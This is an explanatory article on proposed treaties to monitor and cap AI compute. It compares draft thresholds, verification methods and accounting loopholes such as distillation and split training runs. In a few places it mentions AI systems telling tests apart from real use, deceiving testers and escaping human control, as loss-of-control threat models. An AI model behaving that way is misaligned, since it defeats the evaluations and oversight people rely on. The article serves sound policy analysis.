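# Monitoring and capping AI software and hardware by treaty

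## What the requirement asks for

A treaty to monitor and cap artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed form of arms control. States that joined would monitor the software and hardware that run AI and cap the capability of both at a set, low level. No such treaty exists, but research institutes and campaign groups have written drafts since 2023, and several use mechanisms from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

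The requirement makes two demands: close monitoring, and a "set minimum level". The first is plain in its aim, if not in its methods. Outsiders must be able to learn how many AI chips a country has, where the chips are and roughly what they are doing. The second is ambiguous, because a minimum can be a ceiling or a floor. As a ceiling, it holds AI to the lowest level of capability that permitted uses need. As a floor, it makes every system meet a minimum standard of safeguards and leaves capability alone. An invented treaty clause, worded both ways, brings out the difference:

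As a ceiling, the requirement is that each Party ensure that no AI system in its territory exceeds the lowest level of capability that the uses listed in Annex A require. As a floor, it requires each Party to ensure that every AI system in its territory has at least the safeguards listed in Annex A.

The first wording prohibits a company from building a stronger system, however good its safety record, whereas the second allows any system that has the required safeguards.

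Both readings have serious advocates. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes something close to a floor. Above a certain scale of training, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance, and a network of government safety institutes could pause the work if they judged the risk unacceptable. For a developer whose model keeps failing, that pause is in effect a ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an explicit ceiling. It would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, possibly for decades. It is looser than the invented clause because existing models stay in use and narrow applications such as self-driving cars are exempt.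 The ceiling is the main subject here because it is harder to define and check than the floor.

Proponents usually put loss of control first, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will know how to prevent this before they build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large team of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more guarded. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for such a scenario but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. A second, less speculative concern is misuse. Several companies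 added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A third concern is military surprise. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that a state in control of superintelligence could gain a decisive and permanent military advantage, but adds that nobody knows how likely this is. A rival that fears this outcome has a motive to race or to strike first, which a cap that visibly binds both sides might remove.

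The main reason for doubt is what the world would give up. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and AI already does useful work in healthcare, science and education. A ceiling of the MIRI kind would leave most current uses alone, but while it lasted the world would go without the benefits of more capable general systems. Scher and colleagues concede this, along with costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead, a risk of leaked secrets and some new openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse, so the case for a ceiling depends heavily on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Experts disagree widely on that. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at top AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent saw at least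 a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task.

### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The model's behaviour comes from training, not from instructions written by hand. A training program feeds the model examples, measures its mistakes, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats.

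The first stage, pre-training, usually uses the most computing power. The model is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. In post-training, the next stage, the developer may train the model further on narrower material, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

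Inference is the running of the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. The weights no longer change, but the amount of computation still matters, because developers now build "reasoning" systems that work through intermediate steps before they answer, and a longer chain of steps often gives a better answer. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research institute Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. o1 had extra post-training and used more computation during inference. It scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o, with what Epoch AI describes as a small amount of extra computation. A treaty that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a good part of what makes a system capable.

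The software in the requirement is the weights, the code that trains and runs them, and the programs around the model that let it search the web or carry out plans. Software is easy to copy, and once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The hardware is bulkier. AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. A data centre houses thousands of them and supplies electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips, so that many can work on one job. Much the same chips are used for training and inference, so an inspector can't tell which they are doing by looking at a data centre from outside.

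A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Total work is measured in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. People use the word "compute" for both, which often causes confusion.

According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a cluster of about 24,000 chips, each running at roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for a combined 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that full rate, the cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for a new training run, in under 39 hours. One chip would need more than a century. Real clusters run below their peak, so the true times are longer. A limit on the total therefore applies however slowly a developer works, unlike a limit on speed, which would let the developer keep accumulating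 operations.

### Four things a cap can limit

Most drafts begin with training computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold", an amount of computation beyond which states would agree not to develop AI systems at all. A developer can estimate the total before a training run starts, so an inspector can object before the model exists. But computation is an imperfect measure of ability. Models trained with more of it tend to be more able, but this is an observed pattern, not a law, and it is little help in predicting which abilities a model will have.

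A second option is to cap the running speed of a chip, a whole facility or a model in use. Part of the worry about superintelligence is its speed. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2023) describes systems that could operate hundreds of times faster than people. Unlike a training cap, a speed cap would apply to models that already exist. It would also hinder ordinary business, since a data centre needs high speed to serve millions of customers.

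Tested ability is closer to what people fear. A treaty could forbid any model that scores above a set mark on, for example, a test of how much it can help with weapons. But testers need a finished model, so the model the treaty was meant to prevent may already exist by the time it is tested. The tests are also unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

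The last part of the requirement restricts research, and its proponents are visibly uncomfortable with it. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but propose them because better methods weaken every limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the computation a developer needs for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that pace, a run at 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what currently takes 27 times as much computation. A treaty could also try to slow research indirectly by rationing the chips that researchers use. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading models and concluded that caps on computation alone would probably not slow such progress much. Barnett is also one of the four people who wrote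 the MIRI draft, and the finding fits its case for direct limits on research.

### Monitoring and verification

In arms control, monitoring means gathering data that bear on an obligation. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines verification as a judgment, made at the political level, about whether a party is keeping that obligation. For example, metering a data centre's electricity use is monitoring, while a foreign government is engaged in verification when it decides that the readings do not fit the declared work and that the mismatch amounts to a breach. Inspectors in the field normally stop short of that judgment and may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

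Writers on AI use the term "verification" more loosely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, which includes monitoring as well as the judgment about compliance. The older distinction between the two is still worth keeping because it leaves room to ask how much certainty is enough. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has in the past regarded a treaty as "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. That standard tolerates some undetected cheating. For AI, nobody has settled how large a secret training run would have to be to count as significant, or how many weeks would be enough to respond.

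Compliance is harder to judge for a ceiling, such as a limit on training, than for a floor, such as a minimum safety standard. A developer that claims to have met a safety standard can hand over the model and the audit, but a state that claims to have trained nothing above the limit has to prove that no such training took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing are what their owners claim and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The second check is a long-standing problem in arms control, because the violation may be at a site no inspector visited. A floor has some of this problem too, since auditors cannot examine a model they don't know exists.

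What can outsiders establish at all? The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, is a useful guide, though it gives the views of independent scientists and not those of the United Nations. The Board starts from a limitation: many properties of an advanced model are difficult to verify directly, even for its own developer, because the techniques for looking inside a model are not good enough. It then lists what outsiders can verify today or could soon:

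- the amount of computing power, and how its owner divides it between training and inference
- the location of that computing power, coarsely or finely
- the origin of the data that went into training
- whether a developer has followed its protocols for safety tests and mitigation.

The list includes whether a developer ran the promised tests but not how capable or dangerous the model is, which pushes treaty drafters towards limits on computation. The Board gives further reasons for such limits. Advanced AI requires computing power, and the amount used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easy to spot. Chips, unlike data or algorithms, are objects that a government can withhold, and their output comes in units that an inspector can count. Production is also concentrated, with a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 per cent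 of the most advanced AI chips.

Harack and colleagues, however, rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable now and verifiable after five years of serious effort. This is compatible with "today or soon" if one separates counting chips from verifying what they compute. Counting chips is within reach, but verifying their computations, between rivals who expect each other to cheat, depends on equipment that engineers have yet to build or harden. One such approach is to put verification features in the AI hardware itself. The Board reports expert estimates for it ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

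Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations does not show that the limit addresses the danger behind it, which takes a separate analysis. Drafters have mostly accepted that gap in exchange for a rule that inspectors can check, and their treaties set limits by counting operations and chips.

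## How draft treaties write the requirement

Three of the most detailed draft treaties set their main threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP of training computation, but they don't all ban the same things above it, so the number alone doesn't show how strict a treaty would be. Two texts from MIRI ban training new models above the threshold but allow existing ones to run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, read literally, also bans owning or using existing models above it. A fourth text, by Scholefield and colleagues, gives no number and lets government safety institutes choose one.

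### Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession and use

Article II of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* obliges each state to prohibit "the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower Danger Threshold starts at 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation went into them. The treaty defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but includes no test for this, so two governments could disagree about whether the same system was legal.

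Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Article II would outlaw all of them, including copies that people have already downloaded, because it covers "possession and use". Miotti and Wasil probably did not mean to go so far, since their abstract and summary describe only a ban on development. Negotiators would have to decide early whether the treaty should only stop the next generation of models or also remove the current one.

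States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds and could change them. Miotti and Wasil expect the thresholds to come down as methods improve. Yearly reviews may be too slow. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, favour revisions as often as every couple of months. Eventually an international agency would adjust the thresholds, though the treaty only commits states to negotiate about creating one. That agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

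The treaty is least specific about hardware. States must report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the treaty does not define how many chips make a large concentration, so a university could not tell whether its machine room counts. The emergency requirements are more specific. Each state would draw up and regularly test a plan for stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, or for cutting off access to a dangerous model. The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second state ratifies it, so any two countries could bring it into force, even if neither builds advanced AI.

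### MIRI's two texts

MIRI's proposal has two versions, which use the same numbers but differ over who decides. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The other is the agreement that Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published in November 2025 and republished in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference.

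Both versions ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and obtain approval. Monitors may then follow the run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Both versions also ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so a further clause presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and inspectors do not have to prove intent.

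Scher and colleagues picked a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for a limit below what already exists. The parallel is incomplete, since MIRI's texts would not scrap any existing model.

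The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treats any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, and it bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Without this rule, the owner of an old model could add ten times as much new training and stay within the general limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs face no requirement. Little extra computation separated o1 from GPT-4o, so these allowances may permit more improvement than the drafters would like.

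The book's draft is much more exact about hardware than Miotti and Wasil's. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more combined speed than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over a network. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would qualify. States must put every such cluster in a declared facility and open it to monitoring.

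The figure of 16 fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so getting past the ban with unmonitored chips would be slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. The figure is still a guess. According to a note to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, it is twice what the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to fall to eight.

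The two versions have different rules for approving a training run. Under the book's draft, a developer reports the run to a new international agency and may proceed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a run cannot proceed without written approval from both United States and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the training site, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. Their technical body also shares what it learns about a lawful run with the two governments, while the book's agency keeps that information confidential.

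The same split affects who may change the thresholds. In both versions the agency's head can change one at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a governing council consents. Consent requires a majority of 15 states in the book's draft, and both the United States and China in Scher and colleagues' agreement, where each has a veto. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules. But it also means that when better training methods have made a limit too loose, either government can keep it in place by doing nothing.

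Both texts allow safe uses, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The book's draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council for each exception. Scher and colleagues let the technical body grant exceptions unless one of the two powers objects.

### Why existing AI keeps running

Neither MIRI text makes it illegal to run a finished model. This is partly because developers have published the weights of many models above the limit, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using them. They also think inspectors can tell whether somebody is training a new AI far more easily than whether an old one is doing something dangerous. Allowing continued use gives countries a reason to join, because members keep their AI services as long as they accept supervision.

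All this depends on a judgment about how risky it is to run existing models. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running them could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They add that if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, or automate a substantial part of AI development, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, they still call the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today". That claim now has to hold for the models of 2026 as well as those of summer 2025.

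If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that a cluster permitted to run old models is not doing prohibited work, its owner must switch the chips off until they can. The supervising body may also limit the speed of chips or of the connections between them. These limits are meant to separate inference from training, though they might make a running system less able as a side effect.

A requirement to hold AI in operation to a low level would therefore go further than either MIRI text, because it would need a clause limiting which old models may stay in service, how fast they may run, or for what purposes. Miotti and Wasil's "possession and use" comes closest, but it has the weakness that Scher and colleagues point out. A government can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can do much less about DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone could download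 and which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

### A pause that depends on a finding

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, uses computation only to decide which models face audits and a possible pause. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and choose how to calculate it, and could add other measures. Public testers with access to a model's internal workings would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during development. Accredited private firms could audit the developer, and states would have to enforce any pause.

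The condition in Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. They write that the institutes should "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the next sentence, the pause follows if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Present tests cannot certify safety, so many models would probably be shown to be neither safe nor dangerous. If the developer bears the burden, these models wait and the treaty could work much like a ban, but if the institutes bear it, the models go ahead. The proposal also leaves open how long a pause lasts and what would end it.

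Even so, the approach has an advantage over a fixed number. A government that doubts the danger of AI could sign a treaty that stops development only after the government's own institute has seen evidence of danger, whereas signing MIRI's texts would mean accepting the danger first. The disadvantage, as with any cap on tested ability, is that the risky model at least partly exists by the time the evidence appears, and somebody may steal it.

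### The drafts side by side

Scholefield and colleagues also review proposals that set the limit differently. The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, by Tolga Bilge, has a first threshold at 10²³ FLOP and an absolute ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵. The framework convention on AI proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues uses levels of risk instead of numbers. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested regulation from 10²⁴ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵ and also considers the number of weights in a model and whether its expected abilities exceed those of GPT-4. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and two colleagues, treats training computation as a better measure than the number of weights because outsiders can monitor it more easily.

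| Draft | What it bans | What it regulates or monitors | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence at any scale | Development and use between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP; "large concentrations" of hardware | None |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³; superintelligence | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Use of existing models; safe activities, by two-thirds vote of the council |
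| Scher and colleagues | The same | The same, with a list of approved techniques | Use of existing models; safe activities, unless the US or China objects |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Further development of a model after a finding of unacceptable risk | Development above a threshold that safety institutes choose | None; the proposal expressly rejects one for a joint institute |
| Bilge | Development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP; above 10²³ outside a joint laboratory | Development from 10²³ FLOP | The joint laboratory, up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
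| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Development above "unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist | Development above "tolerable" risk, in a joint laboratory only | The joint laboratory, up to "unacceptable" risk |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, a unit that allows different chips to be added into one total. The FLOP figures are not fully comparable, because Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while MIRI's texts either convert to 16-bit operations or count every operation in the format used, whichever gives the higher total.

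Existing law sets much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" class above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's executive order of 2023 asked developers for reports above 10²⁶. A new model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break MIRI's ban but fall below both of these thresholds. Both rules attach duties to large models without forbidding them, so any of the proposed bans would go much further. The recurrence of 10²⁴ in these plans does not show that independent experts have converged on a safe level. The field is small, Miotti and Bilge each contributed to more than one of the plans, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers a best guess.

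### Whether to exempt a joint project

People who favour a cap disagree most sharply over whether to exempt a laboratory run jointly by many states. *Taking Control*, a 2023 policy paper by Miotti and Wasil, reserved development above 10²⁴ FLOP for such a laboratory, the "Multinational AGI Consortium", or MAGIC. Their treaty has no such exemption. It tasks the future agency with researching "highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" to learn how to control them, but leaves open whether the agency could train such systems itself.

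Supporters of a joint laboratory want someone to be able to work on the problem that justifies the cap. Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would build advanced models and study alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, and researchers cannot find this out if they are forbidden to train large models. States that give up their own projects might also accept the cap more readily if they held a share in whatever was built next, and rivals would have less reason to race if they shared a project. Scholefield and colleagues report another argument, that a joint laboratory would help the institutions overseeing an agreement attract technical staff.

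Opponents of exempting a joint international laboratory argue that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build systems above it safely. Scher and colleagues say this includes regulators and international bodies, and that shared control by many nations would not change what an uncontrolled system might do. In their view, states will ask why their own projects may not cross the threshold if it is low enough to cross safely, and the joint laboratory should not cross it either if doing so may be dangerous. Opponents also argue that an absolute rule is easier to defend in public than one that tells every country except a chosen group to stop.

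The dilemma is strong but not conclusive, because it assumes that the danger comes only from the model's size. A joint laboratory with no competitors could work slowly, guard its weights and stop when a test went badly, which companies in a race find hard to do. It offers real protection against theft, misuse and haste, but little beyond extra time and care against a system that deceives its testers and escapes their control. It also adds a risk, since whoever ran the world's only advanced laboratory would hold enormous power.

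MIRI's position is more about when a joint project should happen than whether it should. Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting restrictions, including a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution and an alignment field with years of demonstrated success. A joint project would come at the end of the halt, after researchers had made most of the progress that its supporters hope it would produce. Supporters can fairly ask how the field would build that record without access to stronger models. The exceptions clause partly addresses this by allowing supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations if neither the United States nor China objects.

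### MIRI's path to a full agreement

No government is close to signing a treaty like these, so Scher and colleagues outline six stages that lead up to their draft treaty and continue beyond it. They call the outline a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin to track chips and to fund research on verification.
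2. Officials open secure lines of communication. Once a year each side tells the other in confidence what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use and where its data centres are, but does not hand over weights or algorithms. Each also gives notice of large training runs and deployments.
3. The two governments negotiate the training ban and the controls on chips and research, and try out methods for checking chip use on each other.
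4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the pause to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence under the safeguards that this work has produced.

The cap comes only at the fourth stage. The earlier steps are useful even if it never comes, because a hotline and advance notice of training runs reduce the chance that one side mistakes the other's progress for preparation to attack. But they also take time, and Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in the same paper that delay makes a cap harder to enforce, because chips spread, secret facilities become more likely, and models may become dangerous just to run. The commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller steps that let research and development continue for now, but advises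 against them, arguing that the situation is already out of hand.

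## Capping the computation used in training

Before a treaty can ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, somebody has to work out how many operations a run contains. For models that process text, engineers mostly use an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The chips do about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, when the model reads the token, and about 4 more to work out how the parameter should change.

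For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million, assuming optimistic rental prices. A run a tenth of that size would therefore cost about $700,000, which a small company could afford.

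N must be the number of parameters used per token, because many newer models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times too much.

The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low compared with the computation used to train known models. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much, and GPT-4 took about twenty times as much, according to outside estimates, since OpenAI has not published the number. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. They called a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the range that includes the MIRI limit, "very cautious", even though their threshold would only trigger paperwork and safety tests, not a ban.

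### What a treaty has to count

The formula describes a single training run on a fixed body of text. Developers now do much more than that to a model, and they could shift extra computation into any step that a treaty leaves out. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that existing laws specify the measurement so loosely that the loopholes are easy to exploit. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for such loopholes in American and European law and proposed numerical fixes.

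If a treaty counted only pre-training, a developer could stop that stage just below the limit and then use as much computation as it liked on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and the training code rewards the better ones. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone. They argued that scaling laws, the observed patterns that link computation to performance, describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much computation, and that measuring every later version would be a great burden. Their rule was sensible for deciding who should file a report when the later stages were small, but it would be a poor rule for a ban, since they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would.

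Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, along with large searches for the best training settings if these update the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and its weights are then adjusted based on the results. Generating the attempts is inference, so a developer could claim that only the adjustments are training, although the attempts may use most of the computation. A treaty would have to state that both count toward the cap.

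Synthetic data raises a similar problem if the treaty doesn't count the computation used to generate it. A developer could have a large existing model write and check examples for months, then train a new model on them in a fairly short run, and only that run would count towards the total. A recital in the European Union's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training computation. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which generating data does not do. Their list of approved techniques might close the gap, because inspectors could refuse runs that depend on such data.

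In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Training the student may take little computation, although its ability depends on the computation used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos collected examples in which the saving ranged from 60 per cent to a factor of 50, and they suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would then count as 2 × 10²⁴ and exceed a cap of 10²⁴. They admit that the figures come from experiments designed for other purposes, and a flat factor of ten would overstate the computation behind a student that learned little from its teacher. Having no rule would be worse for a treaty like MIRI's, because the treaty leaves dozens of models above the limit in service, and any of them could be a teacher.

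A treaty could also count too much fine-tuning. At the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, and no inspectorate could follow them all. Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 per cent of the computation used in the original training. They derive this figure from the size of the smallest improvement that can be reliably detected. A model's error on test data varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so an improvement must reach about 2 per cent to be confidently considered real. Under the scaling law they use, error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.15. A 2 per cent fall in error therefore needs 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much computation, an increase of 14.4 per cent.

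A percentage limit allows more further training for larger models. Fifteen per cent of DeepSeek-R1's total is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the fixed limit that MIRI sets for further training of old models. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a method that greatly improved performance with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation, too little for their rule to catch. Without any rule, though, developers could retrain a model under another name. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar gap. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, the bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could have started below that threshold and trained past it without any new duties.

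If a cap applies to each training run separately, developers can avoid it by dividing the work. Ten runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP on the same model add up to 2 × 10²⁴, though none of them breaks the cap. The EU law counts the cumulative amount. Scher and colleagues set their limits per run and have no explicit rule for adding up successive runs, although inspectors could refuse a suspicious series if the runs were large enough to need approval. A safer rule would keep a running total for each model, so that the count for each version includes the computation used for earlier versions. The same method covers models made by combining the weights of several others, or by adding parameters to a trained model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that enlarging a trained model saves 20 to 76 per cent of the computation, and they would adjust the count for that too.

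If a model inherits the training total of the one it was built from, even brief fine-tuning of some existing models would be illegal. Every version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, would start at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already over the cap. A separate allowance for existing models, like MIRI's 10²³ FLOP, avoids this, but it has to cover all later training combined rather than each run separately.

Finally, the count depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and using fewer bits allows more operations per second but reduces accuracy. If a treaty counts only 32-bit operations, as Miotti and Wasil's definition does, a developer who trains in 8 bits has arguably used none. If it converts everything to 16-bit equivalents, 10²⁴ 8-bit operations count as half that number. MIRI's rule uses the higher of the raw and converted totals, so it counts 10²⁴ 8-bit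 operations in full and 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations as 1.2 × 10²⁴. Heim and Koessler add that the law should refer to "operations" in general, not just floating-point operations, because future training may use whole-number arithmetic.

### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

Even if computation is counted perfectly, a fixed cap becomes less effective each year because better methods get more ability from the same computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of rule. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after t years achieves what would have taken gᵗ times as much computation in the first year. At 3 times a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years matches a first-year run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the total for DeepSeek-R1. At 6 times a year, it matches a first-year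 run of 36 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's threshold for oversight also weakens over time. At the slower rate, a run of 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. At the faster rate, this would take about two and a half years.

Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 7.8 months. That is the median across the ten statistical models that fitted the data best, with a 95 per cent range from 1.5 to 17.6 months. It means that the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.9 each year, with a range from 1.6 to about 250. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from the same paper, so it is not an independent estimate.

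*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate. It uses 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests to fit a single scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Models that never took the same test can then be compared by how much computation they needed to reach the same ability. The paper's estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency are higher than earlier ones but, in its words, "broadly consistent with prior work". Anson Ho also worked on the 2024 estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected researchers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a slower rate in image recognition, where the computation needed to match a landmark system fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

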